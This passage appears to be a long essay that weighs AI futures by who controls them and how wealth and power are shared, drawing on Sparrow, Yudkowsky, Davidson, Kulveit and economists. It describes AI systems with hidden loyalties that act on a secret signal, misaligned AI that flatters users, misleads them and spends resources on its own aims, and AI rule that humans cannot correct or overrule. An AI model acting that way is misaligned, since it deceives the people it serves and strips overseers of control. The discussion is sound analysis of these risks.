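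A person-affecting view can count more than the length and quality of people's own lives as part of their interests. On a desire theory, someone who wants humanity to flourish long after her death is worse off if it doesn't, even if she never finds out. If most people alive today have that desire, extinction would harm them more than the loss of 40 years of life each would, and their own welfare would give them a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

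## Control as a criterion: who or what steers the future

A superintelligence that gave everyone a long and happy life would satisfy most theories of welfare. Many people would still object if nobody could ever overrule it, because they care who decides how the future goes as well as how pleasant it is. Engineers also use "control" to mean keeping an AI system inside a secure computer. But a perfectly confined AI could still serve a tyrant, so confinement doesn't determine who steers the future.

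### Authority, correction and influence

Formal authority is the recognized right to make a decision. The power to correct is the ability to stop or reverse a decision, or to replace whoever made it. Actual influence is how much someone's wishes affect what happens.

People can have one kind of control without the others. In Britain, no bill becomes law without the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, so this authority brings very little influence. The shareholders of a large company can dismiss its directors but take almost no part in daily decisions. A president's closest friend may hold no office and still shape much of what the president does.

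| Test case | Formal authority | Power to correct | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Benevolent AI rule | The AI | The AI | The AI, and humans as far as it listens |
| 3. Rule by a few | The group, or a parliament it tolerates | The group | The group and the AI that advises it |
| 4. Gradual loss of influence | Humans | Humans by law, hardly anyone in practice | Mostly AI systems |

Under benevolent AI rule, the superintelligence might consult people about everything from school hours to the settlement of Mars and nearly always do as they asked. People would then have a great deal of influence, but they could do nothing if it stopped listening.

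Under rule by a few, a country could still look like a democracy to a visitor. An elected parliament might go on passing laws, and the group that commands the superintelligence could leave the parliament alone for years, stepping in only when a law threatened the group's position.

In the gradual case, ministers still sign the laws and shareholders still elect the boards. But a minister who can't follow an AI system's reasoning has little basis for rejecting its advice. And even if a government has the legal right to switch off the systems that run the hospitals and deliver the food, it can't do so in practice because people depend on them to survive.

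Lists of scenarios often reduce control to whether humans have it. When humans lose influence gradually, they still hold legal control after losing it in practice. When a few people rule, whether humans are in control depends on which humans are meant.

### The case for keeping the power to correct

The most practical argument for human control concerns the power to correct. It has four premises:

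1. Nobody can verify in advance that an AI ruler's values are good enough.
2. If humans could not overrule or remove the ruler, a serious error in its values would be permanent.
3. If humans kept the power to correct, they would notice and repair many such errors.
4. The harm they prevented in this way would be greater than the harm they did by misusing the power.

If all four are true, humans should keep the power.

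*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives reasons for the first two. Yudkowsky complained that people kept proposing great moral principles for AI with no escape clause in case they had chosen the wrong ones. The programmers might not be the wisest people alive, even the wisest might fail, and humanity might outgrow the principles in a few million years. An AI ruler that had permanently adopted the laws of 1750 would still be returning runaway slaves to their owners.

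The first premise could become false if researchers learned to read an AI system's aims reliably. The argument also applies only to the decision to install an AI ruler, which people would have to make without a guarantee that the ruler would be benevolent. It doesn't show that benevolent AI rule would be bad, since such rule is good for people by definition.

The premises about people are weaker, because people have often used power terribly. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He argues that if AI is aligned, not handing over control could be a grave mistake.

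Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI ruler has a 10% chance of having seriously faulty values, in which case its rule would do 100 units of harm. If people kept the power to correct it, they would repair the fault half the time, preventing 5 units of harm on average. They would also mistakenly overrule a good AI one time in five, doing 20 units of harm each time, or 3.6 units on average. Keeping the power is therefore slightly better, but giving it up would be better if researchers could reduce the chance of faulty values below about 7%.

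The example assumes that mistaken interventions do limited harm, since people can reverse their own mistakes too. If a dictator captured the power to intervene, each misuse might also do 100 units of harm. Keeping that power would then make sense only if the chance of faulty AI values were above about 29%.

Yet the Chinese famine also supports the argument. Farmers who could see the policy failing had no way to remove the leaders responsible. Mao's successors reversed many of his policies after he died in 1976, but an AI ruler would not die of old age. Human misrule is a better reason to divide the power to correct bad policies among many people than to abolish that power.

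Davidson's point is more convincing about ordinary decisions. People could let an aligned AI run the tax system and keep the right to take the job back. But that right can become hard to exercise if it goes unused. To take the job back after thirty years, people would need officials who still understood taxation and another way to collect taxes during the handover.

### Whether a kind master leaves people free

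Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later said he would like to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that humans kept as pets, even the luckiest of them, would have lost something essential.

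Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases his argument on Philip Pettit's political philosophy. According to Pettit, someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces those who interfere to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people themselves understand them.

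The capacity to steer matters whether or not anyone uses it. A rider may drop the reins and let the horse wander where it likes, but Pettit would not call the horse free, because the rider can pick them up again at any moment.

Sparrow argues that people should want to be free, and that freedom requires that nothing dominates them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them because it could interfere in their choices whenever it liked, even if it never did. Sparrow concludes that people should not want one to exist, and that they have strong reason to stop research if there is a real risk that it will produce one.

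Sparrow considers an AI that carries out what people decide after public debate, as a civil service might. He thinks this would not be enough to keep people free, because the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt. A promise would not be enough either if the AI could break it. The AI would have to be unable even to want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and warns that fixed motives would be dangerous if the AI's idea of human interests differed from people's own.

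By this standard, people under benevolent AI rule live very well but are not free. Sparrow expects them to feel that lack of freedom. Like dogs and cats, they would work to please their owner, and they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the owner might react. This harm depends on their being unsure how the AI will behave. If people had lived safely under it for 500 years, few of them might worry about what it might do, and the only remaining objection would be to their status. Pettit's test of that status is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

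Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's argument to God. If God exists, knows everything, can do anything, and always does what is best, then God could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that no such God exists. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject at least one of Sparrow's premises.

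The comparison will not persuade people who already find such a God oppressive. It also sets aside the problem of trust, since God is good here by definition, while an AI would be only as good as its training. But that problem belongs to the argument about correcting errors. If the ruler were certain to be good, Luck's challenge would stand. Luck notes that Pettit himself wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state without domination.

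In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck adds that a loss of freedom need not be bad if the agent causing it gives people as much freedom as possible but can still interfere for the right reasons. This makes benevolent AI rule more attractive, though the AI would still judge which reasons were right.

Another reply to Sparrow is that people already live under institutions they barely influence. One voter among fifty million almost never decides an election, and most people have no say in what foreign governments or large technology companies do to them. This is true of individuals, but millions of voters together can dismiss a government, which gives it a reason to consider them between elections too. Humans could not dismiss the superintelligence, however many of them acted together.

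The reply is more persuasive for people who live under a dictatorship. If they exchanged a cruel ruler for a kind one, and could remove neither, they would gain a great deal and lose little freedom, though they would lose some because human dictators sometimes fall.

Pettit's definition makes domination a matter of degree, which suggests treating it as a harm that people can weigh against other things. Sparrow's claim that superintelligence is disastrous for human freedom, however friendly it is, does not show that the loss of freedom outweighs an end to childhood disease. A parent whose child is dying might reasonably accept domination by a friendly superintelligence that could save the child.

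### Losing influence without a ruler

In the gradual case, there may be no person or machine that dominates. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and several colleagues, describes how humans could lose their influence anyway. *Position*, a version of the paper for a machine learning conference, starts from the claim that institutions have served people reliably only because they needed people to take part.

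Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which people spend on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even selfish rulers have some reason to keep the population healthy, educated and fairly content. Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on, so a belief that led everyone who held it to stop working or eating would disappear along with them.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. Once machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose customers to those that don't. As wages shrink, governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and AI can also do the work of police and officials. Some writers call this an "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich states whose rulers can ignore their citizens. AI systems also write more of what people read and serve as companions to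 more people, so ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them.

It is hard to use one institution to repair another because the pressures spread between them. Suppose a country proposes a tax on AI to protect human jobs. The AI companies spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and advertising against it. Ministers worry that rival countries will move ahead, and many voters now see human workers as slow and careless. The proposal fails, the companies grow, and the next attempt is harder. Nobody here wants humans to lose control, and each decision may look sensible to the person who makes it.

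Competition is the most important step in the argument. One group might tell its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while another with equally good AI adds the condition that humans must stay in charge. If the condition slows the second group down, the first wins, although its humans may no longer be running it. Sceptics reply that an aligned AI could gather power just as quickly on behalf of people who mostly left it alone, so the condition might hardly slow the second group down.

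How far a group falls behind its rival by checking its AI depends largely on whether the checks delay it once or keep slowing its growth. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and would each double them every year. If one stops for a month to check its AI, it will always have about 94% as much as its rival. If continual checks instead slow its growth to 80% a year, it will have 35% as much after ten years and 12% after twenty.

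Davidson accepts some of this account but doubts that it ends with everyone powerless. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. Human owners would also remain the paying audience for culture. They would see that people whom AI manipulated were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing.

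He finds it especially hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power. There are only dozens of them, and if alignment works, each could have a truthful AI adviser to warn them of what was coming. He therefore thinks the process would end in rule by a few, unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

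Ownership can become a formality, like the British monarch's right to refuse a bill. British officials have collected customs duties in the king's name for centuries, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. A person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if she loses them, whereas a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living. Whoever produces most of the culture will also shape what its customers want, because tastes are not fixed.

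Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One could accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleases afterwards. These answers make it plausible that leaders could keep their authority after losing their influence, but they explain less convincingly why a few well-advised owners would all let this happen.

Davidson also sketches the most plausible version of the story he can. About twenty leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that does not seek power but is slightly misaligned. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and they ignore careful studies that find these systems mislead them. They grow used to AI spending an increasing share of the world's resources on its own aims. A minority resists but falls behind because it uses AI less.

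In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a further objection, from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and his colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. The society they describe slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, which he says is unlike most of history. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

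Beliefs about the future can also change it. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause upheaval in the same way, before the AI exists, and calls this a "social singularity". He is probably right that people would resist, since they would lose their jobs and political influence. But they might not succeed, because two sides in a bitter conflict might each hand more decisions to AI to win.

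Davidson thinks a gradual process would at least give people time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it. This advantage over a sudden takeover would be greatest early on, while employers and governments still needed people, because a general strike has little effect in an economy that runs without workers.

### Steering by what people would want on reflection

Humans might also keep their influence if a superintelligence acted on what they would want after careful thought. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

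The same idea applies to moral mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred became more like the person he wishes he were, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what humanity would choose if people knew more, thought faster and had become the kind of people they hope to be. It would also account for how they would influence one another as they matured together. It would then look for wishes that these improved people shared.

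Yudkowsky names three problems that could affect such a prediction. "Spread" means the AI can't tell which of several conclusions a person would reach. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about having a banana and about not having one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now.

Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's wishes were, not on a majority vote, so a strong and settled wish among 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. The AI would also need much more agreement to push the world towards a specific outcome than to prevent one. For example, a prediction that everyone's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but a fair reason not to let anyone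 destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

Within days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on agreement, because requiring compromise could make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He saw the procedure as a starting point. Its main task would be to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

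The proposal addresses the problem of permanent error. If people would predictably regret a rule later, the AI would change it now. The proposal would also give the programmers no more say than anyone else, because Yudkowsky thinks they deserve no more.

It relies on the hope that people's views would converge if they knew and thought more, but they might not. A believer and an atheist could learn every relevant fact and remain opposed because they disagree about what matters. If people agreed on only a few subjects, the AI would leave most questions alone. That may be wise, but it would not help people who needed the AI to settle a conflict.

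The result could also depend on where the process begins. If the AI imagined people learning economics before they learned about animal suffering, they might end up with different values than if the order were reversed. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers have to define "volition" before the AI can use people's volition to improve the definition, and that different initial definitions might lead to different final answers. The programmers could therefore influence the result through how they set up the process, even if they refused to choose humanity's values themselves.

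Another question is why anyone should obey an improved version of themselves. Fred is glad to get the diamond. But suppose the AI predicts that he would give up his religion after twenty years of study, and acts on that prediction today. He has not done the studying and may not want to. Yudkowsky says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different rules apply to a superintelligence, because humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle. But tyrants have often claimed to know what people really want, and although a superintelligence's predictions might well be better, Fred could not check them.

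In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky denied that the AI would be a separate ruler trying to satisfy humanity. He said that if it worked correctly, humanity's collective volition would decide what the AI's code should be. This can reasonably be called influence, since people's real values would shape the outcome. But living people could not stop the AI unless their predicted selves agreed. By Pettit's standard they would still be unfree, unless people who exist only as a calculation can control a ruler.

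### Successors that humans do not control

Coherent extrapolated volition keeps the future tied to human values. Some people think this is unnecessary if AI systems are worthy successors. Hans Moravec called them our "mind children" in 1988, which suggests a comparison with parenthood. Parents shape their children early on, but they have no right to run their children's lives for ever, and most would be glad if their children surpassed them. On this view, if digital minds have rich lives and go on learning, the future would be a success even though no human controls it.

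The comparison with children assumes much of what the argument needs to prove. Human children share their parents' basic emotions and grow up dependent on them, so parents can be fairly confident that their grandchildren will care about love, fairness and play. An AI system might inherit none of this. Parents can also give up control of their children without dying out.

One way to fill the gap is to argue that intelligence brings goodness with it. Luck describes a similar argument about God by the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that a being that knew everything would know which actions were best and, if nothing irrational influenced it, would perform them. A superintelligence might know far more about ethics than people do. But the argument works only if moral truths exist and knowing them is enough to make a mind act on them. A system whose training had given it a pointless goal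 could understand human morality perfectly and still not follow it.

Yudkowsky once held a view of this kind. At sixteen, he thought he only needed to create a powerful self-improving AI and let it act on its own. He later called this a huge philosophical blunder. His example of what could go wrong is an AI that learns to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Few people would call that AI a worthy successor, however intelligent it was.

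In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the dangers of both giving up control and wanting too much of it. He asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or share it. He takes seriously the argument that AGIs would be frightening because they would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," he writes. He admits that the argument is far from airtight. Humans did not evolve to serve chimpanzees, whereas engineers at least try to choose what AI systems care about.

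Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Someone who trusts neither to produce anything good may conclude that the future is safe only if they steer it, and so want extreme control over the universe. He points out that in Yudkowsky's account of the danger, both humans and the AI systems they fear want this control.

That observation is a problem for anyone who rejects successors merely because their values would differ from ours. Other people's values differ from ours too, and so will those of people born in 500 years. If every difference justified control, each generation would have reason to control the next, and each country its neighbours. A more modest standard would be whether successors would leave room for others to live as they choose. Humans could apply it to AI systems and to themselves, although it would be hard to know in advance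 which AI systems would meet it.

Defenders of control might accept successors if humans freely chose them. Consent would answer part of the objection to the fifth test case, in which people die out peacefully, but it would need to be informed, and nobody could withdraw it later. In Davidson's story of slightly misaligned AI, people start to approve of AI replacing them because doing so excuses what they are already doing for profit. When an AI wants to make paperclips, they ask, "who am I to judge?" If a society that got most of its news, entertainment and advice from AI voted to let AI replace it, the vote would be poor evidence that people had thought it through.

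## Distribution as a criterion: who gets the wealth and the power

Humans could keep firm control of superintelligence while a few hundred people receive nearly everything it produces. In the third test case, rule by a few, every citizen has a good home, plenty of food and excellent medical care, and no AI has seized anything. Someone could still object that a small group owns the machines and nobody else has a say.

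### Four things to divide

A society could divide income, political power, ownership of capital and the resources of space with different degrees of fairness. For example, it could share income fairly but political power very unfairly, or the reverse. The division of each can be equal, sufficient (everyone has enough), or merely better than today's.

| | Equal | Sufficient | Merely improved |
|---|---|---|---|
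| Income | Everyone receives the same | Everyone can afford a secure, comfortable life | Everyone receives more than today |
| Capital | Everyone owns a stake of the same size | Everyone owns enough to live on without a wage | More people own shares than today |
| Political power | Everyone has the same say in practice | Everyone has secure rights, and citizens together can remove their rulers | People under dictators gain some say |
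| Space | Everyone holds an equal claim | Everyone has enough for any ordinary plan of life | Everyone gets something from resources that nobody uses now |

A country could have equal incomes and still leave nearly everyone dependent on whoever pays their allowances. Two people might each receive $50,000 a year, one as a government allowance and the other as dividends. A minister can cut the allowance, while the shareholder has a vote in the company and shares she can leave to her children.

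Economic growth can make everyone wealthier, but it can't give everyone more political power. Giving every voter a second vote, for example, would leave each voter's influence unchanged. People who live under a dictator could gain a great deal of power, but only if the dictator lost some.

An equal share of the energy available in space would be far more than enough for anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) puts the Sun's output at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would give each person an eighth as much as the whole planet now receives. A tiny fraction of that share would be enough for any life people lead today, so guaranteeing everyone enough would leave almost all of the energy still to divide.

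### Wages when machines can do the work

The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other productive property. In rich countries the capital share has historically been between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what would happen to it after full automation. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

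Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When owners add hammers but the number of workers stays the same, each new hammer is worth less and each worker's labor is worth more, which limits the growth of the owners' share of income. Suppose machines earn $30 billion a year and their number doubles. The owners' total falls to $24 billion if each machine then earns 40% as much as before, but rises to $48 billion if each earns 80% as much. Robots that can do any job would be more like the second case, because they would not need workers to make them useful.

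Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, illustrate the change with a formula for all the useful thinking in an economy:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

H is human thinking, AI is machine thinking, S is their combined result, and β sets the weight of H. The exponent ω determines whether AI can replace people. If ω is below zero, people and AI need each other, as a car needs a driver, but if it is above zero, AI can do the work alone.

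Suppose β is 0.5, pay follows contribution, and machine thinking grows from 1 to 1,000 while human thinking stays at 1. If ω is −1, the combined result only about doubles, because there is too little human thinking to go with the machine thinking, and people earn 99.9% of what firms spend on thinking. If ω is 1, the combined result grows about 500-fold and people earn 0.1%.

The owners of AI software might not keep the money either. Software is easy to copy, so hardware becomes the scarce part. Growiec and his colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital in the long run, perhaps after a period in which AI companies earn enormous sums.

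Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output rises tenfold and the labour share halves from 60% to 30%, workers as a group earn five times as much. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the labour share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve industrial countries studied, so more automation should raise pay there. It attributes 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But its argument also implies that beyond some point further automation lowers wages, and full automation could go well past that point.

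Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated how automation could affect wages and growth. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines take over every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated, and the economy later grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation, but recover as automation slows and owners build more capital for people to work with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. The simulations depend on assumed speeds of automation, so they are not forecasts, but they show that wages could fall while many jobs still need people.

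### When people still want people

Some services might stay human because customers care who provides them. A concert by a robot would be a different thing from a concert by a person, even if nobody could hear the difference. Trammell returns to this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he describes a consumer whose satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

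K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide this consumer with up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, but she spends a larger share of her budget on human services as K grows. When L is 1, that share is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then she has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to her.

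Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because inventors keep creating new goods for people to spend money on. Mongolians now buy cars and phones, though economists there in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend their money on singers instead. Concerts also take time, and if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might skip them even if they were free. Natural beaches and historical artefacts would stay scarce too, and their owners would collect part of the money that might have gone to performers.

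He may underrate how much people care about one another's company, and he admits that it may be impossible, at any price, to build a machine that people would rather watch than Lionel Messi. But this preference for humans would not help most workers, because a few stars could keep the labour share up while everyone else's wages became a negligible part of the economy.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a labour share of zero is an extreme case that few paths lead to. It requires either machines that can replace people perfectly at everything, or capital that grows for ever because its returns always stay high enough to attract more saving. Returns might not stay that high, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors have to earn back that loss. The capital share might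 then rise to 60% or 80% and stop. Albrecht is right that this would be very different from a labour share of zero, since workers could still earn a large amount in total. But people who own no shares would be taking a serious risk if they relied on the capital share levelling off.

### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from capital, who receives it depends mainly on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

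Ownership of the kinds of property that AI would make more productive is especially concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares that households hold in public companies, and the poorest half own 1%. Many families' main asset is a house, which is of little use for making chips or robots.

Relative wealth might then stay the same forever. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that nobody could rise by working or founding a company, and that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to grow instead. If two equally rich families each earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its earnings while the other reinvests 50%, the first will be about 33 times as rich as the second after fifty years. The rich can also buy into private companies closed to small investors,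 and these companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% to 19% since 2000.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers who became far more productive with imported equipment. If machines can run without workers, that advantage disappears. Oil and minerals would not make up for it soon, since natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

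All this assumes that the owners are human. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, notes that the forecast also assumes humanity survives. Growiec and his colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. In that economy, inequality among humans might even fall in the long run while humanity's share of the world's wealth shrinks toward zero.

### A thousandfold increase and an elite

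Suppose output per head rises 1,000-fold and an elite of 1% keeps 99% of it. In a village of 100 people with an average income of 1 today, total income rises from 100 to 100,000. The one elite villager receives 99,000 and the other 99 share 1,000, or about 10.1 each, so the elite villager receives about 9,800 times as much as any of them.

If everyone outside the elite received ten times today's average income, the effect on each person would depend on what they earn now. The world average is roughly $14,000 a year, so each would receive about $140,000. A labourer on $1,000 would then have about 140 times as much, while a surgeon on $300,000 would lose more than half her income.

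The table compares this outcome with equal divisions. For simplicity, it treats everyone today as having the average income. It measures welfare using the version of Jones's formula in which a person who consumes c times today's average scores 7 − 1/c.

| Division | Ordinary income | Elite income | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | – | 6.00 |
| Equal shares of an 8-fold rise | 8 | 8 | 6.88 |
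| Elite keeps 99% of a 1,000-fold rise | 10.1 | 99,000 | 6.90 |
| Equal shares of a 1,000-fold rise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.00 |

The elite's world is excellent by the standard of absolute welfare. It brings about 90% of the improvement that equal shares of the same output would bring, because nobody gains much from the second hundred-fold increase. This result depends on how welfare rises with income. If it rises with the logarithm of income instead, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last, the figure falls to about 35%.

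Someone who gives priority to the worst off counts a benefit for more when its recipient has less. On this view, the elite's world is better than equal shares of an 8-fold rise, since even ordinary people have more, but much worse than equal shares of a 1,000-fold rise. The inequality is acceptable only if the growth depends on it. Today its defenders can say that large rewards encourage hard work and new companies, but Trammell and Patel point out that this reason disappears once machines do the work. A different reason becomes stronger, because in an economy that grows by building more machines, a tax that discourages saving slows growth.

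Equality of standing means people can deal with one another as equals, without having to please anyone richer or more powerful. The elite in the example has 99 times as much money as everybody else put together, so it could outbid them for any newspaper, lawyer or piece of land. People who care most about standing could prefer equal shares of an 8-fold rise, even though ordinary people would be poorer. Critics reply that it is perverse to make everyone poorer to remove a difference. But money on this scale also buys influence over the law and control of things that stay scarce. An ordinary family with ten times today's income still could not buy a house by the sea if the elite wanted the whole coast.

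A large gap in income would matter less if the rich couldn't turn their money into power. A country could, for example, ban private money from election campaigns and give everyone an equally good AI lawyer. If such rules held, even someone committed to equal standing might tolerate the gap. But the rules would be hard to keep, because the people with the most reason to weaken them would have nearly all the money.

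### Soldiers who can't refuse

A group can also take power directly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in Forethought's 2025 study *AI-Enabled Coups*, and *How to Make the Future Better* summarizes three routes they identified.

- AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders instead of to institutions. A president might order that military AI obey the president personally, whatever the courts decide.
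- AI systems could have hidden loyalties. An engineer or executive might train a model to serve them secretly, and the model might behave perfectly in government offices until it received a signal.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. It would then be like a general staff that nobody else could match.

All three remove an old check on power. Every ruler has needed thousands of soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could disobey, resign or warn the newspapers, and robots that always obeyed would do none of these things. When hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days.

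Developers could restore this check by training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This AI might be more reliable than soldiers, who often obey terrible orders. But it would have to judge which orders were lawful during a crisis, when both sides usually claim to defend the constitution. Humans also could not fully command it, which is what people who worry about control want to avoid. Forethought suggests safeguards that don't depend on the AI's judgement, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government supervise it, and limiting what even senior executives can do with a model.

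Power could also gradually become concentrated among a few people without a coup. MacAskill points out in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that whoever can pay for the most computing power will have access to better thinking than anyone else. This would add to the gradual loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this, because people can have power by being able to destroy things as well as by being needed to make them. AI might let many people do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, and that could force governments to listen to them. This is a disturbing and probably weak foundation for democracy. A reader of their essay objected that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have a reason to keep its human population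 small and confined.

The same danger is the best argument for some concentration of power. If one person in a million would release a deadly virus given the chance, then giving everyone an AI that can design one would enable 8,000 people to do it. A single well-secured project could keep that ability from them. A country with a long lead could also have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage of an intelligence explosion, while close rivals might feel they had to rush.

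This argument supports limits on who can use certain abilities, but it doesn't show that the same few people should decide everything else. Only a few organizations run nuclear power stations, but parliaments, courts and inspectors supervise them. Forethought similarly proposes that the lead in AI be held by several companies within one country, by a coalition of democracies, or by a project that includes the whole world. It also warns that even a democracy that came to dominate the world might turn autocratic once its rulers no longer needed people's labour.

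### The first to reach space

A country or company with a temporary lead on Earth could make the lead permanent by taking resources in space, without attacking anyone. If it captured even a millionth of the Sun's output, it would have more than a thousand times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and its economy could outgrow all the others combined. Almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system, so the rules about who may claim them could affect the distribution of wealth more than any tax law.

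MacAskill calls the worst rule for dividing space resources "seizers keepers", meaning that whoever takes them first keeps them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies as territory, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources violate it. Forethought suggests delaying large claims until countries agree on a division. Countries could sign an agreement that takes effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Most governments think the question won't arise for decades, so they might be willing to sign now, but they are also unlikely to spend time on it.

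### What digital minds could claim

An equal division among people does not settle whether digital minds count. If they do, humans might end up with very little. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. Such a mind might need only a little electricity, experience a year in a day, and feel pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce.

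Trammell shows how this could affect a single fortune. Suppose the consumer from the earlier formula can turn a unit of capital into a happy artificial mind, which she values at 0.1 units of her own satisfaction. She spends about 4.6 units on machine-made goods for herself and the rest on artificial minds, because another unit of goods would add less than 0.1 to her own satisfaction. If she has 1,000 units, the minds get more than 99%.

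She still keeps something because her own first few units are so valuable to her. A government that wanted only to maximize total welfare might leave humans nothing. If digital minds gained 1,000 times as much from a unit of energy as even a starving person did, the energy used to feed people would always produce more welfare if it went to digital minds instead. Few people would accept this, and most moral views give them grounds to refuse. On a person-affecting view, for example, minds that nobody has created have no claim to resources. This argument doesn't apply to digital minds that already exist. If they can suffer and hope, it would be hard to justify giving them less merely because they run on chips.

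Each side would give up little in a compromise. Suppose resources grow to a million times what humanity uses now, and humans receive a thousandth of them. If the human population stayed the same, each person would have 1,000 times as much as today, and digital minds would give up only 0.1% of the total. Someone who insists on the maximum would still object, but anyone less strict could accept the loss. Like the cosmic bargain, though, the agreement would depend on much stronger minds keeping their word.

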